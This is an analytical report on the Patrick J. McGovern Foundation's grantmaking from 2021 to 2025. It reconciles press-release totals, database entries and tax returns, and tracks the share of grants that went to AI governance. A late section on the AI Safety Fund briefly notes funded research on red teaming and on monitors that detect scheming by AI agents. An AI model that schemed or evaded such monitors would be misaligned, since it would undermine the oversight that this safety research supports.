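# Patrick J. McGovern Foundation grants, 2021–2025: what was announced each year and how the portfolio changed

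## The foundation and how it publishes its grants

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a private foundation in Boston that makes grants to nonprofits, universities and international bodies, mostly for work with data and artificial intelligence. It held $1.53 billion in assets at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a page of figures from the foundation's tax returns. Its grantees range from UNESCO to an after-school computing club in Lowell, Massachusetts.

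The foundation publishes enough to test whether its giving rose every year from 2021 to 2025 and whether the money moved from data projects to the governance of AI, as a quick reading of its announcements could suggest. However, its records count different things, so a sum from one will often contradict a sum from another.

### From a publishing fortune to an AI funder

Patrick J. McGovern founded International Data Group, the company behind the magazines Computerworld, PC World and InfoWorld. In 2000 he pledged $350 million to create the McGovern Institute for Brain Research at MIT. He died in 2014.

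Accounts differ on when the foundation began. Inside Philanthropy's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science Are Top of Mind* (2021) gives 2015. The Boston Globe gives 2017 and traces the money to a gift from McGovern's estate. Granted's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a profile on a grant-search site, dates the tax authority's ruling on the organisation to 1990. The tax returns explain all three dates. The legal entity is old, but it had $216 in June 2014. It took in $12 million in the year to June 2015, $1.151 billion in the year to June 2017 and $218 million the year after.

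Vilas Dhar, the foundation's president, first appears in the returns as a trustee in the year to June 2017. Melinda Cantor ran the organisation as executive director in 2019 and 2020, while Dhar chaired the investment committee. By the 2021 return, he was both trustee and president. He later served on the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Patrick McGovern III and Elizabeth McGovern still sit on the board.

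The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation turned to AI gradually. Its grants database lists four awards for 2017, worth $10.2 million, of which $10 million went to the brain institute at MIT. The first AI awards followed in 2018, with prizes at MIT Solve (a competition for social entrepreneurs), a roundtable at the Aspen Institute and a small grant to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group. For 2020, the database lists about $9.9 million in awards now labeled "Solidarity", many of them for food banks, shelters and Covid relief. In January 2021 the foundation announced $40 million for "AI and data for good" in a headline on its news page, and within two months it was calling itself a data science and AI philanthropy.

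That second description comes from a merger announcement. On 30 March 2021 the foundation signed an agreement to absorb the Cloudera Foundation, which the data company Cloudera had set up in 2017 to help nonprofits use data. According to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's press release, the Cloudera Foundation brought its staff, a $9 million endowment and $3 million of existing grants. The added endowment was small, equal to about 0.6 percent of the $1.5 billion. The staff mattered more, as five Cloudera Foundation employees were to join 13 at McGovern, and their chief executive, Claudia Juech, was to head a new programme called Data and Society.

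*Letter from President Vilas Dhar* describes the programme as short "accelerator" partnerships to draw insights from a dataset, longer partnerships to improve how an organisation handles data, and public workshops. Dhar also welcomed eight nonprofits that Cloudera already supported, including the children's charity Terre des hommes. The Accelerator in the foundation's later grant lists follows this model, giving a nonprofit money for one data project and help from the foundation's own data staff.

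According to the release, the merger needed regulators' approval and was expected to close in the second quarter of 2021. It very probably went through, since the 2021 and 2022 returns both list Juech as a paid vice president.

### Three records of the same money

Press releases are the record of the grants that most people see. In 2021 the foundation announced grants in batches by theme; since December 2023 it has published one long list a year. A release gives a total dollar figure in its title or first lines (the headline total), then lists each grant's recipient, purpose and amount. The sum of the listed grants (the itemised total) may not match the headline total. Each release records what the foundation was willing to announce on the day it was published.

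The grants database is a table on the foundation's website that covers awards from July 2017 onwards. For each award, it lists the grantee, purpose, amount, location, year and focus area (the foundation's own label, such as Climate or Digital Health). It is the most convenient source for calculating totals, but staff update it weekly, so those totals can change.

Form 990-PF, a private foundation's yearly US tax return, covers grants paid and other charitable spending, so its totals include more than a grant list does. For 2024 the foundation reported $73.4 million in charitable disbursements, while Grantable's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a summary of the same return, lists 165 grants totaling $66.2 million. The returns also include payments that are missing from the database. One is the largest grant in the 2022 return, which according to GrantExec's *The Patrick J Mcgovern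 Foundation Inc* was $2.3 million to the Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund, a charity that holds money for donors to give away later.

The tax returns come out late, and one covers only six months because the foundation moved its year-end from June to December in 2020. From 2021 on, its tax years match calendar years.

### Awards, instalments and grants that will not match

A foundation *awards* a grant when it commits the money and *pays* it when the money leaves the account, which may happen in instalments over several years. The return for the year to June 2016, when the foundation was still tiny, shows the mechanism clearly. The data site Siviq reproduces its raw entries. The foundation began that year owing $500,000 on earlier grants. It committed $148,000 in new ones and paid out $607,500, which left $40,500 still to pay:

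$500,000 + $148,000 − $607,500 = $40,500

Was 2016 a $148,000 year or a $607,500 year? Either answer is right, depending on whether one is counting promises or payments.

The recent lists have the same ambiguity. Conservation X Labs, a conservation technology group, received support for spotting beetle attacks on giant sequoias from satellite data. The foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) lists the grant at $131,667. *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, the foundation's release for 2025, lists a grant for the same purpose at $122,500. The database has a single award of $254,167, dated 2024, which is the sum of the two figures. The releases therefore list two instalments of one award, and part of what looks like new giving in 2025 was committed the year before.

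The Accelerator grants show the same pattern a year earlier. The foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists $40,000 for Girl Effect, a nonprofit for adolescent girls, while the database lists $100,000 for the same project, dated 2022. At least eight other Accelerator grants in that release are also exactly 40 percent of a 2022 award. Adding the release's 2023 figures to the database's 2022 figures would count that money twice.

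| Recipient | Press releases | Database | Combined totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation X Labs | $131,667 (2024), $122,500 (2025) | $254,167 (2024) | Equal |
| Malaria No More Fund | $600,000 (2024), $650,000 (2025) | $565,492 (2024), $684,508 (2025) | Equal, at $1,250,000 |
| Jhpiego, for HealthTech Hub Africa | $500,000 (2023), $500,000 (2024) | $472,000 (2023), $528,000 (2026) | Equal, at $1,000,000 |
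| UNESCO | $1,500,000 (2023), $1,500,000 (2024) | $1,443,760 (2023), $1,584,377 (2024) | Database higher by $28,137 |
| Girl Effect | $40,000 (2023) | $100,000 (2022) | Release covers 40 percent of the award |

Instalments do not explain everything in the table. For Malaria No More, $34,508 has moved from one year's grant to the next. For Jhpiego, a global health nonprofit, the date has moved as well. The grant announced in December 2024 has no 2024 entry in the database, but one with identical wording is now listed under 2026. In both cases the combined total is round and unchanged, which suggests that the foundation set the total first and later adjusted the split.

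The differences in UNESCO's grants are harder to explain. Its 2024 grant is $84,377 larger in the database than in the release, while its 2023 grant is $56,240 smaller, so the two differences do not cancel out. Exchange rates or money left over from an earlier year could explain them, but this is a guess, as the foundation gives no reason in either place.

Some grants appear only in the database or only in the annual release. For example, the database lists a $500,000 award for 2024 to SIRUM, which redistributes surplus medicine, but that year's release does not include it.

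A grantee's name can also differ between the releases and the database. A small project often receives its money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts grants on the project's behalf, and the foundation may list either one. The 2023 release lists a $200,000 grant to the Institute for Nonprofit News for a fact-checking model, while the database lists Gigafact as the grantee and the institute as its sponsor. Other organisations have changed their names. Bridges to Prosperity in the 2025 release, for example, is Fika in the database. Matching entries by purpose and amount is usually safer than matching them by name, though the purpose can also differ.

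### Today's labels on yesterday's grants

The focus areas need the most caution because the foundation has relabelled old grants. The 2023 release lists 27 grants under "Education + Workforce", and the database now lists all 27 under "AI Fluency". They include general support for Kids in Tech, the after-school club in Lowell, and $250,000 for a racial equity initiative at Management Leadership for Tomorrow, a career-development nonprofit. In February 2021 the foundation had filed its tech education grants under another heading, "Tech + Workforce".

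The new AI Fluency label is an odd fit for some older grants. The foundation now applies it to a 2020 award of $850,000 to MIT, most of it for research on the science of punishment, and to a 2020 grant for technology upgrades at Homeboy Industries in Los Angeles. A chart of AI Fluency spending over time would therefore make it look as if the foundation was teaching people about AI years before it used the phrase.

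Other grants have changed category rather than name. Of the 13 grants listed under "Journalism + Media" in the 2023 release, eight are now listed under "Data as a Public Good". The World Resources Institute's Data Lab, an environmental data project, was a Climate grant in 2021, a Data as a Public Good grant from 2022 to 2024, and a Climate grant again in 2025. Its stated purpose was identical in 2024 and 2025. On a chart by focus area, data work would appear to lose $1.5 million and climate work to gain $1 million between those two years, although the project stayed the same.

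The focus-area labels matter for testing the idea that money moved from data to governance, but they are weak evidence of what the foundation intended when it made a grant, and the yearly lists for 2024 and 2025 don't include them. The label closest to governance, Emergent AI ("Emergent AI + Society" in 2023), holds most of the grants on AI policy and ethics. It also holds some grants for building nonprofits' own capacity and a 2021 grant for video games in children's hospitals. A 2025 grant to HealthAI for strengthening the regulation of AI in health is under Digital Health. An AI governance grant is better defined as one whose stated purpose is rules, policy, oversight or accountability for AI, whatever its focus area. Applying that definition means reading the grants one at a time, and some classifications will be debatable.

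### The $500 million

On its database page, the foundation puts its charitable contributions since inception at "nearly $500 million". In its 2025 release, it cites $500 million in grants "over the past decade" and, in the same sentence, ranks itself among the largest supporters of "public-purpose AI". It does not claim there that all $500 million went to AI, though a hurried reader will probably take it that way.

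The tax returns rule out that reading. The foundation disbursed $217 million in the year to June 2017, just before the database begins. Neither ProPublica's summary nor the database shows who received it. Charitable disbursements from July 2017 to the end of 2024 come to about $338 million. Adding the $75.8 million announced for 2025 brings the total to roughly $413 million, including running costs. The foundation can reach $500 million only by counting at least some of the $217 million.

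An older figure supports this. Inside Philanthropy put the foundation's grants at about $295 million in the spring of 2021, and disbursements between July 2017 and December 2020 account for only $74 million of that. So the foundation had given out more than half of the $500 million before it began presenting itself chiefly as a funder of data and AI.

Not all of the foundation's funding since 2021 has been for AI. It gave $1.5 million to World Central Kitchen for work in Ukraine in 2022, $450,000 for relief after the Maui emergency in 2023, and $250,000 to Oxfam for Gaza and the West Bank in 2024. Counting every dollar from 2021 to 2025 as AI funding, including relief and salaries, would give a total of about $340 million.

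## Grants announced by theme, January 2021 to January 2022

In 2020 the foundation's most visible grants went to pandemic relief, to which it committed $8.6 million that spring. The foundation's *Foundation awards COVID-19 response funds for data modeling, clinical protocols, mobile tools* lists Ariadne Labs in Boston, for clinical protocols, and Northeastern University, for modeling the spread of the disease, among the first recipients. *Foundation supports COVID-19 response efforts to protect vulnerable, connect families* describes later grants for quarantine space for homeless people in a Suffolk University dormitory and $500 emergency payments to families in Northern California.

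On 17 December 2020 the foundation announced another 21 grants worth $5.7 million. That took its pandemic and community support since March to $14.7 million, according to *Foundation awards $5.7 million to support vulnerable communities as pandemic surges* (2020). Four of the grants, for $500,000 each, funded food relief at groups such as the Greater Boston Food Bank and World Central Kitchen.

Relief and data work overlapped from the start. In *Foundation joins global leaders at Davos to shape future of AI leadership* (2021), the foundation said it spent more than $20 million on data science and AI in 2020, including on pandemic response. Adding the $14.7 million of relief would give at least $34.7 million, but the 2020 awards in the grants database total only about $33.9 million, so some grants, such as the one for Northeastern's disease models, very likely count towards both figures.

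### January 2021: climate, health and a $40 million promise

The foundation announced its first themed round of 2021 on 21 January, with 14 grants for climate and health. The grants add up to $4.64 million, and *New grants target climate action and digital health* (2021) gives the total as $4.6 million. More than a quarter of the money, $1.2 million, went to the Trinity Challenge, a new coalition to improve how the world uses data in health emergencies.

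Most of the other grants paid for data that an organisation needed before it could do more advanced work. The Himalayan Cataract Project received $500,000 to test standardised records of cataract surgery, as a step towards a global standard. The Environmental Defense Fund received $250,000 for an AI-generated map of the world's oil and gas infrastructure, to help its MethaneSAT satellite mission measure methane emissions. WattTime also received $250,000. It was promoting "emissionality", a way of judging a wind or solar farm by the emissions it would avoid in its location.

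A week later the foundation committed $40 million, the lead item on its news page. *Foundation commits $40M to advancing AI and data for good* (2021) presents this as a doubling of its data science and AI grantmaking for 2021. The money was for grants in climate, health, technology education and jobs, with some for AI ethics and data stewardship. The foundation also promised a free data consultancy for nonprofits and backed the World Economic Forum's new Global AI Action Alliance, which Vilas Dhar was to co-chair.

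### Digital health and the Rajasthan risk model

Four announcements between 10 December 2021 and 19 January 2022 covered nearly all the awards that the database dates to 2021. The first, *Foundation announces new grants to accelerate potential of digital health*, had a headline total of more than $5.8 million. Its 18 grants add up to $5,816,977.

Nexleaf Analytics received the most, $580,000, to help Malawi and its neighbours use data to keep vaccines cold. Duke University received $555,056 to work with Aga Khan University on ways for hospitals to audit and monitor their AI systems. The foundation filed this grant under health, although it is clearly about AI governance. Two more grants paid for rules about health data: $427,324 for a framework with the government of Zanzibar and $400,000 for one led by Indigenous groups in the United States. These two and the Duke grant together account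 for almost a quarter of the round.

Khushi Baby, a nonprofit that builds health-record software with the government of Rajasthan, India, received grants in both health rounds. The January grant was $100,000 for a data system and a machine learning model for maternal and child health. The December grant was $243,000 to help add such models to the state's community health platform.

The difficulty in Rajasthan is unreliable data. The state keeps digital records of about 1.5 million pregnancies a year, according to MIT Solve's *Khushi AI*, the nonprofit's own account of the project. But health workers often make up the readings. Some enter a blood pressure of 120/80 for every woman, even where the equipment is known to be faulty.

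Khushi Baby therefore built its system to work in two stages. Software checks each entry against about 40 rules and estimates how reliable it is. A neural network then weights the entries by that estimate and predicts each mother's or infant's risk. Nurses receive a ranked list, so a nurse with 200 to 500 mothers in her care can begin with the 10% at greatest risk. *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020) describes related software that scores nurses each month on how carefully they record data.

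Khushi Baby's early results were decent, though less impressive than they look. It trained a model on 30,000 records from rural Udaipur to predict acute malnutrition in infants. The model identified 86.5 percent of the malnourished infants, 75.9 percent of those it flagged were malnourished, and 74.3 percent of all its predictions were correct. If the three figures come from one test, about 63 percent of the infants in it were malnourished, so it is fairer to compare the model's 74.3 percent with the 63 percent that flagging every infant would have gotten right. The test covered only infant malnutrition, while much of the case for the project concerns dangerous pregnancies.

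The work reached patients. Khushi Baby now uses the state platform's data to calculate risk scores for pregnancies. In Udaipur, its field staff check high scores with nurses and visit women when necessary.

### Climate grants and the Accelerator

The climate round of 16 December 2021 included ten Accelerator grants of $100,000. The Cloudera Foundation had picked the programme's first five grantees in February 2021, shortly before it agreed to the merger, so these ten were the first chosen under the McGovern name.

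The foundation's *Data and Society Accelerator Program* (2021) describes a nine-month grant that includes 40 to 50 hours of staff time and up to $100,000 for expenses. A nonprofit applies with a hunch about something its own data might reveal. Foundation staff help it turn the hunch into a question that data can answer, prepare the data, and load them onto a cloud platform. The nonprofit then has up to six months on the platform to look for an answer.

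The programme lets a small charity find out whether it needs an analytics system before buying one. The foundation defines success as a conclusive answer and a clear next step, so a "no" is an acceptable result. The next step may be fixing gaps in the data.

The ten projects, which the foundation describes in *Foundation awards $4.5M including new Accelerator grants*, ranged in subject from soil carbon to offshore wind. The Wild Chimpanzee Foundation wanted to use machine learning to identify species in camera-trap videos. The Open Contracting Partnership, which works on public procurement, planned to combine budget, map and population data for the Indian state of Assam to help distribute flood defences and relief supplies more fairly.

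The other 11 climate grants were larger and more conventional. Conservation International received $750,000, partly for a planning tool for governments. The World Resources Institute, WattTime and Digital Democracy received $500,000 each. World Data Lab received $200,000 for a "World Emissions Clock" with real-time estimates of greenhouse gases by country and sector. These 11 grants total $3.55 million. The Accelerator's $1 million brings the itemised total to $4.55 million, which the foundation rounded down in its headline.

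### Technology education and community relief

The largest of the five rounds was announced on 4 January 2022 and had the least to do with AI. *Foundation awards more than $10 million to drive digital equity* lists 28 education and workforce grants worth $6.025 million and 16 community grants (under the heading "Solidarity") worth $3.985 million, for a total of $10.01 million.

The two largest grants on the list, $750,000 each, went to the Markle Foundation's Rework America Alliance, which helps unemployed and low-wage workers get better jobs, and Team Rubicon, a disaster relief group. The Hidden Genius Project, which teaches technology skills to young people of color, and the Greater Boston Food Bank each received $500,000.

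AI appears in the stated purpose of only nine of the 44 grants, and those nine total about $2 million. One of them, $200,000 for Natives in Tech, paid for a three-week AI camp and a curriculum designed for Native students. Another, $250,000 for Polaris, was to analyse data from the US human trafficking hotline. A third went to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, for work on the supply of cyber and AI talent. Much of the rest is typical of what a large Boston foundation interested in schools and jobs would fund.

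### AI and public data, January 2022

The round of 19 January 2022 matters most to the idea that the foundation moved from data to governance. *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI* divides the round's $9.735 million almost evenly between 12 grants under "Emergent AI" ($5.05 million) and seven under "Data as a Public Good" ($4.685 million).

| Emergent AI recipient | Amount | Purpose |
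|---|---|---|
| Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund | $1,000,000 | Equitable and publicly accountable technology |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | $750,000 | Research on large AI models, automation and public-sector AI governance |
| Harvard's Belfer Center | $550,000 | Managing new technologies in the public interest |
| Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | $550,000 | The institute's own priorities |
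| World Economic Forum | $500,000 | Global AI Action Alliance |
| Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences | $300,000 | General support, including an ethics review |
| All Tech is Human | $250,000 | Building the organisation |
| CyberPeace Institute | $250,000 | Security and rights of vulnerable communities online |
| OECD.AI | $250,000 | Global AI policy and indicators |
| Open Data Institute | $250,000 | A framework for responsible data stewardship |
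| Access Now | $200,000 | Digital rights of people at risk |
| NationSwell | $200,000 | Public trust in AI |

Stanford HAI, Oxford, the Belfer Center, the World Economic Forum and OECD.AI (the AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) together received $2.6 million, just over half of the Emergent AI money. These grants came ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the foundation had made similar grants earlier. The database lists 2020 awards of $500,000 each to Stanford HAI, the Oxford institute and the World Economic Forum, and a 2019 award of $250,000 to the Electronic Privacy Information Center for work on AI policy and human rights.

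It is harder to tell how much of this funding was for governance. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) describes the alliance as a way to speed the adoption of "inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI", so a grant to it supports both spreading AI and setting conditions on it. The foundation was also funding a body that its own president, Dhar, helped to lead as co-chair.

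AI governance was a small but established part of the portfolio in 2021. Grants to OECD.AI, the Belfer Center, the World Economic Forum and Duke, for its work on auditing health AI, totaled about $1.9 million, or 6 percent of the awards dated that year. Including the grants to Stanford HAI, Oxford and the Public Interest Technology fund, which had broader purposes, brings the total to about $4.2 million, or 14 percent.

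The data half of the round included its largest grant, $2 million to the United Nations Foundation for the Global Data Access Initiative, a project of the UN's data innovation programme, Global Pulse. The Coleridge Initiative received $1 million to help US federal and state agencies use their own data. It gives approved users secure access to confidential records and trains agency staff to draw evidence from them.

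A much smaller grant of $200,000 went to New York University and MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps journalists request government documents, for an AI tool called Gumshoe. A freedom of information request can produce thousands of pages, most of them useless to the reporter. Gumshoe ranks the text and sorts it into relevant and irrelevant passages, and MuckRock says it adapts to a journalist's investigation over time. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that it worked best on large sets of emails.

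NYU researchers had already built a prototype of Gumshoe. The grant was for building a proper user interface, adding Gumshoe to MuckRock's public records platform, DocumentCloud, and providing training and small grants to newsrooms that wanted to use it.

### What the 2021 awards add up to

All five headline totals match the grants listed beneath them, allowing for rounding. The years need more care.

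| Announced | Theme | Grants | Headline total | Itemised total | Year in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | Climate and health | 14 | $4.6 million | $4,640,000 | 2020 |
| 10 December 2021 | Digital health | 18 | Over $5.8 million | $5,816,977 | 2021 |
| 16 December 2021 | Climate | 21 | $4.5 million | $4,550,000 | 2021 |
| 4 January 2022 | Technology education and relief | 44 | Over $10 million | $10,010,000 | 2021 |
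| 19 January 2022 | AI and public data | 19 | $9.7 million | $9,735,000 | 2021 |

The database lists each round announced in January under the previous year, probably because the foundation approved the grants that year and publicised them later. The Gumshoe grant supports this explanation, since NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, announced it on 15 December 2021, five weeks before the foundation did. Sorting the grants by press release date would move $19.7 million of 2021 awards into 2022.

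The database has 102 awards for 2021, with an itemised total of $30,110,108. The four releases from December and January also list 102 grants, totalling $30,111,977. The database total is $1,869 lower because it lists a grant to a Central American health network at $3,000 less and an Accelerator grant for flood mapping in Honduras at $1,131 more. The database also lists $200,000 for the Committee to Protect Journalists, while the releases instead list $200,000 for the HEAL Initiative, a health workforce programme in San Francisco.

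That leaves the awards dated 2021 about $10 million short of the promised $40 million, even with nearly $4 million of community relief included. Adding the January 2021 round brings the total to $34.8 million. ProPublica's summary of the foundation's tax return lists $43.1 million in charitable disbursements for 2021, but that figure includes running costs and can include instalments on older grants. The foundation may have met its target by counting some of those costs or instalments, or other grants that it awarded in 2020 and announced in 2021.

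They also do not show growth. The database total fell from about $33.9 million in 2020, when pandemic relief increased giving, to $30.1 million in 2021. But moving only the January 2021 round to the year it was announced changes this to a rise, from $29.2 million to $34.8 million.

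## The larger grants of 2022 and the first full-year list in 2023

After no growth in 2021, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's grant total almost exactly doubled in 2022. Its database lists 127 awards for the year, totaling $60,259,465. A search found no press release giving a total for 2022, so the main record of the year is the database, which uses present-day labels.

### Bigger grants in 2022

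Most of the increase came from large awards. The foundation made three awards of $1 million or more in 2021, worth $4 million together, and 24 in 2022, worth $30 million. The other 103 awards in 2022 averaged about $294,000, roughly the average for all awards in 2021.

| Focus area in database | Awards, 2022 | Itemised total | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fluency | 35 | $14,669,151 | Quad Fellowship, $2,000,000 |
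| Data as a Public Good | 15 | $11,250,000 | New America, $2,000,000 |
| Emergent AI | 15 | $9,776,713 | Stanford HAI and the UN technology envoy's office, $1,500,000 each |
| Digital Health | 22 | $7,738,604 | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, $1,000,000 |
| Climate | 17 | $7,724,997 | WattTime, $2,000,000 |
| Solidarity | 10 | $7,400,000 | World Central Kitchen, $1,500,000 |
| Tech for Good (Accelerator grants) | 13 | $1,700,000 | Four awards of $200,000 |

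The three largest awards fund very different work. New America, a Washington think tank, received its $2 million for work on technology and democracy. The Quad Fellowship is a scholarship for graduate students in science and technology. WattTime's award was for Climate TRACE, a coalition that uses satellite and other data to estimate greenhouse gas emissions.

At least half of the 24 large awards went to organisations that already had smaller grants from the foundation. Grants to the Open Data Institute and to Breaktime, a Boston group that works with homeless young adults, each rose from $250,000 to $1 million. The AI Education Project, which teaches schoolchildren about AI, had its grant raised from $200,000 to $1 million.

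Grants to AI policy groups also grew. Stanford HAI's grant doubled to $1.5 million and the OECD's quadrupled to $1 million. The UN technology envoy's office received $1.5 million for "the protection of human equity in a digital age", and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace received $1 million to explore policy frameworks for AI and other new technologies. These four grants make up just over half of the Emergent AI money.

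Even so, AI governance's share of the total did not grow. Only five of the 2022 awards (those to the OECD and Carnegie, and three small ones) were clearly for AI rules, policy or oversight. They total $2.45 million, or 4 percent of the year's awards, down from 6 percent in 2021. Adding Stanford HAI, the UN envoy's office and three other grantees with broader purposes (the Public Interest Technology fund, the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs) brings the share to 13 percent, compared with 14 percent in 2021.

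### The first annual list

On 20 December 2023 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced $66.4 million for 148 organisations. The release lists 155 grants under eight headings, but they add up to about $3.5 million less than the announced total.

| Category in release | Grants | Itemised total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent AI + Society | 21 | $13,065,000 | Stanford HAI and UNESCO, $1,500,000 each |
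| Digital Health | 24 | $10,206,360 | Science for Africa Foundation, $1,422,000 |
| Climate | 24 | $10,145,500 | Conservation International, $1,500,000 |
| Education + Workforce | 27 | $9,670,000 | The American AI Forum, $1,000,000 |
| Solidarity | 17 | $7,250,000 | American Red Cross, Blue Star Families and Breaktime, $1,000,000 each |
| Data as a Public Good | 17 | $6,460,000 | World Resources Institute, $1,500,000 |
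| Journalism + Media | 13 | $5,550,000 | Thomson Reuters Foundation, $1,000,000 |
| Accelerator | 12 | $600,000 | Three grants of $80,000 |
| All | 155 | $62,946,860 | |

All 12 Accelerator grants in the release are instalments of awards that the database dates to 2022. The release omits the thirteenth Accelerator grantee of 2022, Thrive Chicago, which the database now marks as defunct.

Without the Accelerator, 143 grants remain. In the database, the same 143 are dated 2023 and total $62.3 million, only 3 percent more than in 2022. The press releases alone could easily make 2023 look like the year of the big increase, because a few themed rounds were followed by a list worth $66.4 million.

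Large grants became rarer in 2023. The release lists 15 of $1 million or more, down from 24 in 2022, and none reaches $2 million. But seven of the 15 are in Emergent AI + Society, compared with five of the 24 in 2022.

### The "missing middle"

The release opens with generative AI, which the public had discovered a year before, and a promise to keep the public's interests from falling behind. Vilas Dhar argues that funders should give attention to a "missing middle", which he describes as "the vast space of opportunity to leverage AI and data solutions" for social benefit in the near future. He does not say what lies on either side of it. He probably meant that the companies building the largest models had plenty of money and distant dangers had plenty of attention, while few people were paying for nonprofits to use methods that already worked.

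Many of the grants fit that reading. Open Climate Fix received $600,000 to test machine learning forecasts of renewable energy in Rajasthan. Jhpiego received $695,000 to model which HIV patients in Nigeria are at risk of interrupting treatment. Global Fishing Watch received $300,000 for a model that detects forced labour at sea. The stated purposes of only two of the 155 grants mention generative AI, one to make health data systems work together and one to limit AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

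Other grants, such as Breaktime's $1 million, have no visible connection to AI. About 60 grants on the list name AI, machine learning or a related technique in their stated purpose, and they are worth about $30 million, a little under half of the itemised total. This count will miss some projects, since a grant for a "bioacoustics analysis platform" may well involve machine learning without mentioning it. Still, the list does not support The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *McGovern Foundation Awards $66 Million to Advance A.I. for the Public Good* (2024), which reported the awards a fortnight later and described the whole $66.4 million as money for products and policies that show AI's potential for good.

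Still, the change from 2022 is large. By the same count, about 30 of the 2022 award descriptions mentioned AI or a related technique, and those awards were worth about $13 million, or 22 percent of the total. Some of the difference comes from how the grants were described. All Tech Is Human, a network for people working on responsible technology, received $300,000 in 2022 to effect change in "the tech for good field" and another $300,000 in 2023 for "the AI for good field".

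### Did data lose money to AI policy?

The two tables suggest that the portfolio changed. Funding for Data as a Public Good fell from $11.25 million to $6.46 million, while funding for Emergent AI rose from $9.8 million to $13.1 million.

Most of the fall in data funding comes from relabelling, mainly of the eight journalism grants that the database now counts as data. Under the database's labels, data grants totalled about $10.3 million in 2023, a fall of only about $1 million.

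Data funding appears to fall from 2022 to 2023 because grants to the Public Interest Technology fund are labelled differently in the two years. The fund's $1.5 million grant in 2022 is now labelled as data, and its $1 million grant in 2023 is labelled as Emergent AI. If both grants are counted as Emergent AI, data funding rises slightly, from $9.75 million to $10.3 million, and Emergent AI funding rises from $11.3 million to $13 million.

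Funding for AI Fluency, the current label for education and jobs, fell the most, from $14.7 million to $9.7 million. Almost all of the drop occurred because the Quad Fellowship is not in the 2023 list and the foundation placed five grantees' 2023 grants under other headings. Climate and health each gained about $2.4 million.

Governance funding grew in 2023 but did not take money from data projects. The foundation highlights this growth in its release, claiming "more than $12 million" for responsible AI through policy and research, but does not list the grants behind the figure. The amount is close to the total for the Emergent AI + Society category, which also includes $250,000 for translation for refugees and $400,000 for a crisis simulator and related work.

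Across all headings, 11 grants worth $7.5 million have a clear governance purpose, which is 12 percent of the itemised total. Adding broader grants to Stanford HAI, the Aspen Institute and the Public Interest Technology fund brings this to $11.3 million, or 18 percent. The $12 million figure is therefore somewhat high.

The rise from 4 to 12 percent is also somewhat overstated. UNESCO, Brookings and the Thomson Reuters Foundation account for $3 million of the $7.5 million, and all three had 2022 grants with vaguer purposes. UNESCO's, for example, was for using AI "to promote equal opportunities in the digital world". Without these three, the governance share in 2023 is about 7 percent.

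### The AI Safety Fund

One of the 11 grants, unlike any the foundation had announced before, gave $1 million to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, for the AI Safety Fund. The fund pays outside researchers to study the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. (McGovern's release lists one of the companies as "Philanthropic", presumably a slip for Anthropic.) According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund began with more than $10 million from the four companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. McGovern's share of the initial money was therefore at most a tenth.

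The fund's main purpose was to develop better tests for dangerous capabilities. These include evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The companies depend on such tests to judge their own products, so there is a good case for paying outsiders to design them.

The arrangement was also awkward because charitable money was helping some very rich companies keep a promise they had already made. The four companies had told the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. In the fund's defence, the money went through Meridian, which had an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience.

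The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had invited to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limits funding to research on deployed versions of models, which excludes any that a company is still testing before release.

A second group of 11 projects, sharing more than $5 million, followed in December 2025. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, would build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without needing access to the model's inner workings. SecureBio would test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois would study the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers.

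Meridian, the AI Safety Fund's independent administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over management of the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, the industry body of the companies that build frontier models, now runs a fund for testing them. The McGovern Foundation could hardly have foreseen this in 2023, but it makes the grant look less independent than it did at the time.

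The foundation does not seem to have made another grant of this kind in 2024 or 2025. The closest is probably a $400,000 grant in 2025 to the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group in California, for evaluating and reducing the risks of large language models.

### Other grants for AI rules and risks

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also received $400,000 in 2023, for work on the risks of open-source AI. This work was close in subject to the AI Safety Fund's, but it produced analysis for policymakers and AI companies. That December, with the foundation's support, the institute published a report on how access to a large model affects the harm the model can do. *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* argues that "open" and "closed" are too crude as categories, because a company can release some parts of a model and keep others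 back. The report instead assesses risk along a gradient of access.

This was useful groundwork for a debate in which people often meant different things by "open". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025) describes two years of supported work, which also included a study of malicious uses of AI.

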